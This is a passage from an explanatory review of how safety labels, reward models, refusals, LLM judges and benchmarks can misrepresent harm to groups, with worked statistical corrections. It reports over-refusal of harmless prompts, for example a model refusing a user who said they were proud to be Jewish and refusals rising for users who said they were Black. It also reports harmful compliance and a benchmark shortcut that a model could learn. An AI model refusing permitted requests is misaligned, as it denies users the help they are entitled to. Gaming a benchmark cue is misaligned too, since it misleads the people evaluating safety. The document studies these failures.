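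Prediction error can also hide serious damage. Suppose a filter checks a model's outputs and accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues show that this can raise the average loss per word fragment (the logarithm of perplexity) by no more than

−(ln ε) / *n*,

where *n* is the length of the text. A filter that blocked 99% of all texts about female actors would therefore raise the loss on a 100-fragment text by at most 0.046, which is less than 2% of the standard model's loss on C4. A large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

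Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers' interest had shifted from filtering pretraining data to later measures, such as preference training. Many recent reports describe their filters in one sentence or not at all, so outsiders can't check whom the filters affect. Research on cleaning the data continues. For example, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) trains models on a detoxified version of a hate speech dataset.

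There is some evidence that developers can leave toxic text in without losing general ability. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), raising the share of text taken from 4chan, an abusive forum, from 0% to 20% barely changed a model's score on a test of general knowledge (31.2% and 32.8%). But filtering can also help the groups it under-represents. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing the toxic 3.4% of sentences from a small corpus significantly reduced the model's measured social bias, more than removing the same number of non-toxic sentences did.

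### Preference training

To train a chatbot, developers usually show annotators two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*, typically by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Anything the annotators consistently favoured, including a writing style, can raise the score.

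In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against AAE. They started with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 examples. Software then rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. In earlier tests, AAE speakers had found each grammar rule at least 91% accurate. They gave the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

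A reward model is accurate on an example if it scores the better answer higher. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by one to seven percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Some errors concerned safety. One model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but it scored the answer with the PIN higher when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

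Mire and colleagues also compared an AAE answer with a mainstream answer to the same AAE prompt. Every reward model scored the mainstream answer higher on average, so training a chatbot with these models would tend to reward it for replying to AAE speakers in mainstream English. They didn't train a chatbot to test whether it would learn to do this.

These results depend heavily on the software's translations. When Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and mainstream versions written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant preference. This test doesn't refute the main result, because the texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models aren't built to judge. But in the main result, the models may have been penalising odd-looking text rather than dialect. A comparison with random misspellings, like the one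 Kim and colleagues used for image filters, would help to show which. Yang's later tests also gave mixed results. Reward models scored words found only in AAE higher than words found only in standard English, but in full reasoning problems the penalty for dialect varied with the task and the model.

Fully trained language models seem to lean towards standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six models it tested assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one, even after a passage in AAE. When the models had to choose between the two, most chose standard English, but Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split. These models had been through every stage of training, so the lean can't be attributed to preference labels in particular.

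A preference label also measures more than harm. Annotators may choose an answer because it is more helpful, more accurate, longer or better written, and some of RewardBench's labels are based on the assumption that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker one's. A low score for an AAE answer is therefore not a judgement that the answer is harmful. It may even match what users want, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because a user who writes in AAE has no reason to want a worse answer.

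### The feedback loop

Developers also use existing models to choose and label the data for new ones, so a bias could reinforce itself. Parts of this loop are well documented. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes how the creators of the FineWeb-Edu corpus had the language model Llama 3 score web pages for educational quality. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the filter for another corpus, DCLM, was trained to recognize good text partly from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers.

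This kind of selection can greatly reduce a dialect's share of the training data. Deas and colleagues' classifier found AAE in 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, the general web corpus, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. Most of that drop may be due to the preference for educational pages, where AAE is rare regardless of who scores them. The detoxification experiments also show that a filter that disfavours a group's language can make the next model worse at predicting it.

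Preference data also contain a lot of model-written text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models react to the writing styles of particular model families, and that a few families supply much of the widely used open data. It predicts that this bias is likely to affect any reward model trained on those data. Similarly, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* used a language model to rewrite toxic sentences instead of dropping them, and measured bias fell surprisingly little. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the rewriting may have added the model's own biases.

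Claims about the whole loop go further than the evidence. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) attribute models' poor handling of AAE directly to its scarcity in pretraining data, but they tested only finished models. Showing the cause would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of AAE and tracking how they handle it through preference training.

It is also unclear whether the bias would grow. In the earlier example, the classifier that copied its labels wrongly flagged 15% of Group 2's harmless messages. If it labels the next dataset, the false-flag rate stays at 15%, however many times developers repeat the process. It grows only if each new model adds mistakes of its own. If each one also flags a share *e* of the harmless messages that the previous labels passed, the rate after the next round is

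*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ + *e*(1 − *f*ₜ).

With *e* at 5%, the error rate rises from 15% to 27% in three rounds. Fresh human labels or a better model could instead lower it. None of the studies described here tracked a group's error rates through successive rounds of training and relabelling, so they support the claim that bias can pass from one model to the next, but not that it grows each time.

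## Are refusals, judges' verdicts and benchmark scores biased proxies too?

Developers test a finished chatbot by counting how often it refuses requests, having an LLM judge mark its answers safe or unsafe, and scoring it on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test cases. They treat a refusal as harm avoided, an "unsafe" verdict as a sign of a harmful answer, and a benchmark score as a measure of safety in use. Each measure can misrepresent harm, but there is less evidence than for toxicity labels that the errors fall on particular groups, and that evidence is mixed.

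### What a refusal shows

A chatbot that refuses a harmless request hasn't prevented any harm. It can also sound cautious while giving a harmful answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes of two open models in ten languages. In several languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a direct no would be impolite, they tended to refuse indirectly. Counting refusals by searching for phrases like "I cannot" will probably miss more of them in those languages.

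*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured the share of harmless prompts that 21 open models refused (over-refusal) and the share of harmful prompts that they answered unsafely (harmful compliance). The table shows four of these models on one of the study's four benchmarks.

| | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
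| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03. With so few models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship could still exist. But a high refusal rate does not guarantee safety. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely.

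### When the user states an identity

Haq and Saldías tested whether refusals depend on who seems to be asking. They gave two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Some prompts included a short biography in which the user mentioned their race or nationality. Others had no biography and gave the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singaporean English. The Wikipedia text stayed the same. The models produced over 24,000 responses, but Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone.

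| User | Refused |
|---|---|
| Black, stated in a biography | 28.9% |
| White, stated in a biography | 20.7% |
| Singaporean, stated in a biography | 18.8% |
| No biography, AAE | 5.4% |
| No biography, standard English | 4.5% |
| No biography, Singaporean English | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safeguards, but the table doesn't support this for AAE. Users who wrote in AAE were refused far less often than users who said they were Black, but slightly more often than users who wrote in standard English and said nothing about themselves. Most of the gap between AAE users and users who said they were Black comes from including a biography at all. Adding a biography of a White user raised refusals by 16 percentage points, and changing "White" to "Black" raised them by another 8. Only Singaporean English brought refusals below the level for standard English.

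Most of these refusals also had little to do with safety. Of the 1,743 that Haq and Saldías counted, 38 were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is understandable for a fragment like "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Haq and Saldías reply that every user sent the same fragments, so a real need for more context wouldn't vary with the user's race. This is a good argument that Gemma treated users differently according to their stated identity, but it doesn't show that a safety mechanism was responsible. The White biography drew more outright refusals (15) than the Black one (7).

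The content of the answers also changed slightly. An automatic classifier scored how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia sentence. Compared with answers to White users in the same condition, answers to users who said they were Black were 0.005 less negative, and answers to AAE instructions were 0.006 more negative. Answers to AAE instructions were therefore less softened, but few readers would notice a difference this small. Less softening isn't obviously a disadvantage either, since a blunt answer about a politician's conviction may be more accurate.

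One model's tendency to ask for more text is weak evidence about chatbots in general. An earlier study that Haq and Saldías describe does give some support for the effect of a stated identity. In it, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users whose biographies suggested little education or poor English.

### When the request is about a group

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) kept the user constant and changed the group that a harmful request targeted. They adapted prompts from an existing dataset into 800 templates for requesting demeaning text, such as a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve good schools, and filled each with 41 groups in turn. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B were generally most likely to refuse when the targets were transgender, Jewish, Muslim or Mexican, and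 least likely when they were men, Americans or Taoists, except that GPT-4o's responses didn't differ significantly by gender.

These requests were harmful, so refusing was the right response, and a low refusal rate meant that a model under-detected harm to the group named. Khorramrouz and Levy treat any difference between groups as bias because only the group's name changed between requests. I don't think every difference is bias, because demeaning text about a persecuted group may do more damage than the same text about Americans, and a model that judged harm well might refuse the first more often. But that wouldn't excuse every difference. One model wrote an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology firms, adding only a disclaimer.

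Comparing refusal rates between groups is also misleading if the test contains more toxic prompts about one group than another. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 60% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about Group A are toxic, the model refuses 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5 = 43.5% of them. If only 30% of the prompts about Group B are toxic, it refuses 21.5%. The model appears to be about twice as strict with prompts about Group A, although it treats both groups identically.

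Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

adjusted refusal rate = *r*₀ P(harmless) + *r*₁ P(toxic),

where *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the model's refusal rates for harmless and toxic prompts about the group, and the probabilities are the shares of harmless and toxic prompts in the whole benchmark. If the whole benchmark is half toxic, the adjusted rate in the example is 32.5% for both groups. In the real data the correction was small, at most 1.2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model.

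Refusal rates still differed widely between groups among harmless prompts alone, where the mix of harmful and harmless prompts can't be the cause. Llama-3.1-8B most often refused harmless prompts about Jewish people (16.3%) and Latino people (11.5%). Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Both the correction and the over-refusal rates rely on the benchmark's labels. The group comparisons use ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups that GPT-3 generated. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026) reports that people agreed only moderately on which ToxiGen statements were harmful. Some of the refused prompts labelled harmless may therefore have been harmful. If mislabelling is more common for some groups, the correction will carry that bias into the adjusted rates.

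Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Their most striking result is that Airavata responded unsafely to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on prompts about women (0.2%), and DeepSeek-R1-7B did worst on prompts about Jewish people (0.6%).

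### Why the toxicity findings don't carry over

When a toxicity filter over-flags African American English (AAE), it disadvantages people who write in that dialect. With a chatbot, the user and the people the request concerns may belong to different groups. A refusal denies the user an answer, but it may protect the people the user wanted to attack. For example, users who say they are Black get worse service if the chatbot refuses them more often, while refusing more attacks on Jewish people protects them better. A table of refusal rates by group therefore can't show who is at a disadvantage unless it also records whether the group made the requests or was their subject, and whether the requests were harmful.

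The early toxicity classifiers gave AAE tweets much higher scores than white-aligned ones, while Gemma refused AAE and standard English instructions at similar rates. This may be because the classifiers learned from labels that linked AAE with offensive language, whereas many things besides toxicity labels shape a chatbot's refusals. The tasks also differed, because Haq and Saldías put only the instruction in dialect.

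Kim and colleagues tested two further safeguards for image generators, PromptGuard and SLD. PromptGuard blocked harmless prompts much more often when they were in dialect than when they were in standard English, while SLD was largely unaffected by dialect.

### LLM judges across languages and dialects

An LLM judge could misjudge answers more often in some languages or dialects than in others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by having six judges rate the same chatbot answers in English and in Google Translate versions in five other languages. Some answers gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and others responded to requests about violence and crime.

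The judges disagreed far more about what "safe" means than about any particular language. On the violence and crime answers, their agreement about safety (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, though their verdicts matched about 90% of the time in all three languages. Alpha is sensitive to how common each label is, so the lower values may partly reflect a scarcity of "unsafe" verdicts. On the advice answers, alpha was close to zero in every language. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

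Individual judges also gave different verdicts on the same answer after translation. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one English answer safe but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning. The English answer had no warning either, so the Hindi verdict was arguably the better one. The study had no human labels to compare with the verdicts, so it can't show whether judges are generally too lenient or too strict in any language.

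Other tests do include human labels, but an overall agreement figure can hide poor agreement in a single language. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, used GPT-4o as its judge and had bilingual people check 5% of the verdicts. The resulting kappa of about 0.64 covers all the languages together, so the judge could still be poor in some of them. Vij and colleagues had people check the judge separately in each language, and concluded that it was promising but still needed human oversight, especially when an answer mixed safe and harmful elements.

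For dialects, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small language models rate ToxiGen statements in 60 language varieties, most of them produced by software. The models' "dialectal consistency" averaged 96%, while their ratings matched human ones only 49% of the time. The first figure sounds reassuring, but it comes from

consistency = 1 − average |accuracy in the standard variety − accuracy in the dialect|.

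This compares how often the model is right, not which kinds of errors it makes. A judge that is right half the time in both standard English and a dialect would score 100% for consistency, even if its mistakes were always too lenient in standard English and always too harsh in the dialect. A fair test would report both kinds of error for each variety.

Evidence from related tasks suggests such errors are likely. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), two models based on GPT-4o-mini missed joy in AAE texts 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English. Mire and colleagues found that reward models, which also score answers, were less accurate on AAE. Neither study tested LLM judges' safety verdicts, but a judge that fails to recognise friendliness in AAE could easily mistake it for hostility.

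### When a language model replaces the annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label training data as well as to evaluate answers. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text abusive across several datasets, while others trained on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5, consistently labelled too much. These tendencies aren't necessarily label bias, because a model might overlabel everyone's text equally. But if a developer uses one model to label a whole dataset, that model's tendency will affect all the labels.

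*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers some evidence against a general demographic bias. It compared three models' labels with human ones on four tasks and found that the models didn't consistently agree more with annotators of any particular gender, race or level of education. But agreement with annotators doesn't show whether the models misjudge some groups' messages more than others'. A model could agree equally well with Black and white annotators and still over-flag AAE if both groups over-flag it.

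Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a statistical test for deciding when a model can take an annotator's place. It draws three human ratings for each item, swaps one for the model's rating, and checks whether agreement suffers. With *R*ₕ for the alpha of the human panel and *R*ₘ for that of the mixed panel, the model passes if the data show with enough confidence that

*R*ₘ > *R*ₕ − 0.1(1 − *R*ₕ).

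In other words, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. The researchers tried 11 models on the DICES chatbot conversations described earlier, where human agreement was about 0.20, so a model could pass even if it lowered agreement to just above 0.12. Four passed when the researchers pooled all the raters: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

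The failures show that a result for the whole pool doesn't guarantee the same result for each group. They don't prove that these models misrepresent Latinx raters, because a model also fails when the data are too noisy to show that it passes. In the researchers' simulations, when raters belonged to a large group and a small one with different views, a model that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated the pool. A test like this would favour a model that, like most annotators, missed the coded threat in the earlier example.

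Testing a model separately on each group wouldn't reveal errors that it shares with the human annotators, a limit that Omar and colleagues acknowledge in their own test. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless answers in AAE and 3 of every 100 in standard English. Human checkers make the same mistake on eight of the ten AAE answers and one of the three standard ones. If they catch the rest and make no other mistakes, the check will record two errors per 100 in each dialect. The judge will appear equally accurate in both, although it wrongly flags AAE more than three times as often. Any statistical correction that treats the checkers' labels as the truth will keep the mistake, and so will a vote among several LLM judges that all make it.

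### A safety label that image size can predict

A benchmark's safety labels can correlate with image size, a fault unrelated to groups of people. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined six benchmarks that pair an image with a request and label the situation safe or unsafe. In the chat part of one of them, MSSBench, unsafe images tended to be larger files than safe ones. A rule that called an image unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right in 82.3% of the 1,200 cases. The rule matched or beat every commercial model tested except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 88.4%; there were seven in total.

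A model could therefore score well on this test without recognising danger. Rules based only on image files did little better than chance on the other five benchmarks, reaching 58.2% at most, but some of those had different weaknesses. On HoliSafe, for instance, models could rank the cases about as well from the written request alone as from the request and picture together.

Barrios and Barrios then made a smaller version of the MSSBench chat test on which the size rule did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on it, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, the same as before. These two models evidently weren't relying on image size. The shortcut is a bigger danger when a model is trained on the benchmark, because the model could learn to use it.

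This is a different fault from label bias, because image size could predict the labels even if every label were correct. Removing the cue helps, but better annotators wouldn't. The two faults can overlap when the cue is tied to a group, as dialect may have been in the tweet datasets described earlier. Image size isn't tied to a group here, and the audit didn't compare groups of people.

The audit also separates recognising danger from labelling it correctly. Let *R* be how often a model gives the unsafe scene in a pair a higher risk score than the safe one, *A* the accuracy of its labels, and *A*∗ the best accuracy it could reach by moving its cut-off. Then

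*R* − *A* = (*A*∗ − *A*) + (AUC − *A*∗) + (*R* − AUC).

The first term is the accuracy lost to a badly placed cut-off. The second arises because the scores of safe and unsafe scenes overlap, and the third because some scenes can be told apart only by comparing each with its partner. On the MSSBench chat cases, the medians for the three terms across 14 open models were 4.1, 5.5 and 3.4 percentage points. A model can therefore get a low benchmark score partly because of a poor cut-off, even if it usually ranks the more dangerous scene higher.

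A model can label a scene correctly and still give an unsafe answer. In one case, a user standing on a railway track asked which camera settings are best for photographing moving trains. The small model LFM2.5-VL-3B correctly labeled the scene unsafe when asked to classify it. When given only the photograph and the question, it recommended a fast shutter speed and didn't mention the track.

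## Can the bias be estimated when the true harm was never recorded?

Researchers can't estimate how biased labels are from the labels alone. They need other information, such as what later happened to the people who received the messages, or more careful judgments of a sample of the messages. Without such information, the estimate depends on assumptions about how the errors arise.

### What people do after a toxic comment

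Wikipedia's volunteer editors leave comments on one another's "talk pages", and the site keeps a public record of every edit. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) used Perspective to score 57 million of these comments in six languages, and classed a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six scales. The study measured how the number of days on which recipients edited changed between the 100 days before a toxic comment and the 100 days after. It then subtracted the change among similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment.

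Editors of the English edition lost 1.2 active days on average, and losses in the other five languages ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 days. Newcomers' chances of continuing were 1.8 times lower if they received a toxic comment after their first or second edit. Lost activity is a closer measure of harm than an annotator's opinion, although some people who are badly hurt keep editing. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider quarrel on the site could have caused both the toxic comment and the editor's withdrawal.

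The study didn't compare groups of editors. It cites a survey in which women who experienced toxicity were more likely to stop contributing, but the survey doesn't show whether a given toxicity score means the same thing for women and men. The study also warns against comparing the six languages, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in each.

Even a direct comparison of groups would require assuming that harmful messages affect recipients equally in both groups. In the earlier example of two groups, suppose that each harmful message reduces its recipient's active days by two and each harmless one has no effect. On average, recipients would lose 1.3 more days after a flagged message than after an unflagged one in Group 1, but only 0.6 more in Group 2, because more of Group 2's labels are wrong. But the same difference between groups could appear with equally accurate labels if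 the people who receive Group 2's messages lost fewer active days after abuse.

Errors in toxicity scores can also distort studies of this kind. In simulations by Smirnov and colleagues, random errors generally made the estimated effect too small, while errors that depend on the author's identity can bias it in either direction. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared Perspective with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly called comments toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but that relationship disappeared when the human labels were used. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used automated text classifiers, and only one reported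 correcting for the classifier's errors.

### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose that reviewers whose judgement everyone accepts check a sample of messages that already have ordinary labels. They can then measure the false-flag rate *f* and the detection rate *d*, which is 1 minus the miss rate. If *p* is the flagged share of all the group's messages, the earlier equation for that share becomes

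*p* = *f* + (*d* − *f*)*h*,

and solving for the harm rate gives

*h* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. For the two groups, it gives:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 13.5% | 20.5% |
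| Harm rate, using each group's own error rates | (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10% | (20.5 − 15) / (70 − 15) = 10% |
| Harm rate, using pooled error rates | (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5% | (20.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 15% |

Across both groups, annotators caught 160 of 200 harmful messages (80%) and flagged 180 of 1,800 harmless ones (10%). These pooled rates are accurate averages, but using them to correct each group's flag rate turns a 7-point gap in flags into an estimated 10-point gap in harm, when the real gap is zero. Subtracting the same false-flag rate from both groups leaves the gap unchanged, and dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two pooled rates, then widens it.

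Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. LLM judges marked answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for correctness rather than safety, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a *d* − *f* of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

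The direction of the bias is also easy to misjudge. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 200 model responses and found 112 unsafe. The study's judge, GPT-4o-mini, had passed 13 of the unsafe responses and flagged one of the 88 safe ones. The paper concludes that its reported rates of harm are slightly too low for every method it tested. But with these error rates, the judge underestimates harm only when more than about 9% of responses are unsafe. Below that level, false flags outnumber missed harm and the judge overestimates it. The 9% is rough because it depends on a single false flag.

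### How many messages must someone check?

If reviewers are going to check a sample of messages anyway, they could ignore the ordinary labels and count the harmful messages in that sample. The labels are worth using only if they make the estimate more precise.

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts with the flagged share of all messages and adds a correction from the checked sample:

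*h* = *p* + (checked harm rate − checked flagged share).

If reviewers check 200 of Group 2's messages and find 20 harmful, while the labels flag 41 of them, the estimate is 20.5% + (10% − 20.5%) = 10%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the labels a weight, λ:

*h* = checked harm rate + λ(*p* − checked flagged share).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

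The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, around the true harm rate of 10%. They apply when reviewers check 200 random messages from each group and ordinary labels exist for a practically unlimited number of other messages.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked sample alone | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| Misclassification formula | ±3.7 | ±9.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 | ±5.4 |
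| PPI++ | ±2.8 | ±3.8 |

Group 2's labels are so poor that two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the labels would. PPI++ helps a little, but the estimated gap between the two groups would still have a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The group with the worst labels needs the most checking, so a sample that matches each group's share of the population will usually be too small for a minority group.

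Real judges are often no better. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the formula to give a more precise estimate than the human votes alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points when the actual lead was 4.8.

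### When the checked sample doesn't match

Prediction-powered inference needs a checked sample that represents the messages being measured. Suppose reviewers want plenty of harmful examples, so they check 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages from Group 2. The labels flag 42.5% of this sample, although 50% of it is harmful. The method adds the difference of 7.5 percentage points to the flagged share of all messages, 20.5%, and estimates that 28% are harmful. The misclassification formula still gives 10%, because the detection and false-flag rates don't depend on how much harm the sample contains. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

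But the formula fails if the checked messages are easier or harder to judge than the rest. If the harmful messages among those checked are mostly blatant abuse, reviewers might measure a detection rate of 95% instead of 70%, and the formula would give 5.5 / 80 = 6.9%. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, shows how easily error rates can change. After it transformed its questions, automated judges disagreed with the reference labels more often in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. A model helped produce those reference labels, and experts checked only samples of them.

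The same problem arises when researchers apply old error rates to new data. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, had crowdworkers label comments on news topics from August 2021, then used those labels to interpret Perspective's scores for each week of 2022. They estimated that 12.9% of comments on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit were toxic. To extend the 2021 results, they had to assume that something had stayed the same, either the chance that a comment with a given score is toxic or the spread of scores among toxic and non-toxic comments.

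The choice of assumption can change the estimate a lot. If harm in Group 1 doubled to 20% and the annotators' error rates stayed the same, they would flag 22% of messages. The misclassification formula would correctly give 20%. Assuming instead that 67% of flags were still right, and that 1.2% of unflagged messages were still harmful, would give only 15.6%. This second assumption could be better if the mix of messages had changed instead. Wu and Resnick find that the choice matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

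Acting on a label can change its error rates too. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the health-cost data. Using cost as the label wrongly marked 37% of patients without high medical need as high-need, but 64% of those in the care programme, probably because closer supervision costs money. Similarly, a platform that watches an account more closely after one flag could change its labels' error rates, so estimates from a sample checked before the policy began might no longer hold.

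### Inferring the truth from agreement

When researchers have no trusted sample, they sometimes compare several imperfect labels. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek to rate the same 400 responses. Both labeled 36 unsafe and 325 safe, Llama Guard alone flagged 26, and the DeepSeek judge alone flagged 13. They agreed on 90% of the responses, but this doesn't show which judge was right about the other 39. Even if at least one judge was right about every response, the number of unsafe responses could be anywhere from 36 to 75.

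A third judge helps, under certain assumptions. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so the data give seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the harm rate and two error rates for each judge. With two judges, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a method for this kind of problem in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and repeats the two steps until the answers settle. The hidden truth is called a latent variable. The standard model assumes that, once the truth is fixed, one annotator's mistakes are unrelated to another's:

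P(*Y*₁, *Y*₂ | *Y*∗) = P(*Y*₁ | *Y*∗) P(*Y*₂ | *Y*∗).

Annotators who share a bias violate this assumption. Suppose three annotators label Group 2's 1,000 messages, and all of them flag the same 135 harmless messages and miss the same 30 harmful ones. They agree on every message, so fitting the model gives an estimate that 20.5% of the messages are harmful and an error rate of zero for each annotator.

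Suppose a fourth annotator judges all 1,000 messages correctly. This person flags only 70 of the 205 messages that the others flag, so the model estimates the one accurate annotator's detection rate at 34% and gives their answers little weight. Real annotators also make unrelated mistakes, which the model can estimate and remove, but it can't remove the mistakes they share.

LLM judges can also share blind spots. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes ten "confident misses", all responses that people had labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Ten known misses can't show how often these judges fail, but a method that relied on agreement among the three would probably call at least nine of the ten responses harmless.

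Latent-variable models are more convincing when the measurements have different sources of error. In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021) applied one to data from the health-cost study. They treated health as a hidden quantity that affects eight measurements, including cost, blood pressure and the number of chronic conditions. Black patients had 0.96 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same cost-based risk score. Adjusting the prediction of cost for race reduced the gap to 0.58, and predicting the hidden quantity instead of cost reduced it to 0.05.

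That last result is weaker than it looks, because the model used the number of chronic conditions as one of the measurements that defined health. Poor access to doctors could also reduce both a patient's spending and their recorded diagnoses, which would violate the independence assumption. Still, errors in blood tests and medical bills are less likely to be correlated than errors by annotators who read the same sentence under the same instructions.

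The model also estimated how biased each measurement was. At the same estimated health, costs were 22% higher for White patients. This estimate treats the other measurements as unbiased. If every measurement could be biased by an unknown amount, the model couldn't separate a real difference in health from a difference in how doctors record it.

### Assuming what the data can't show

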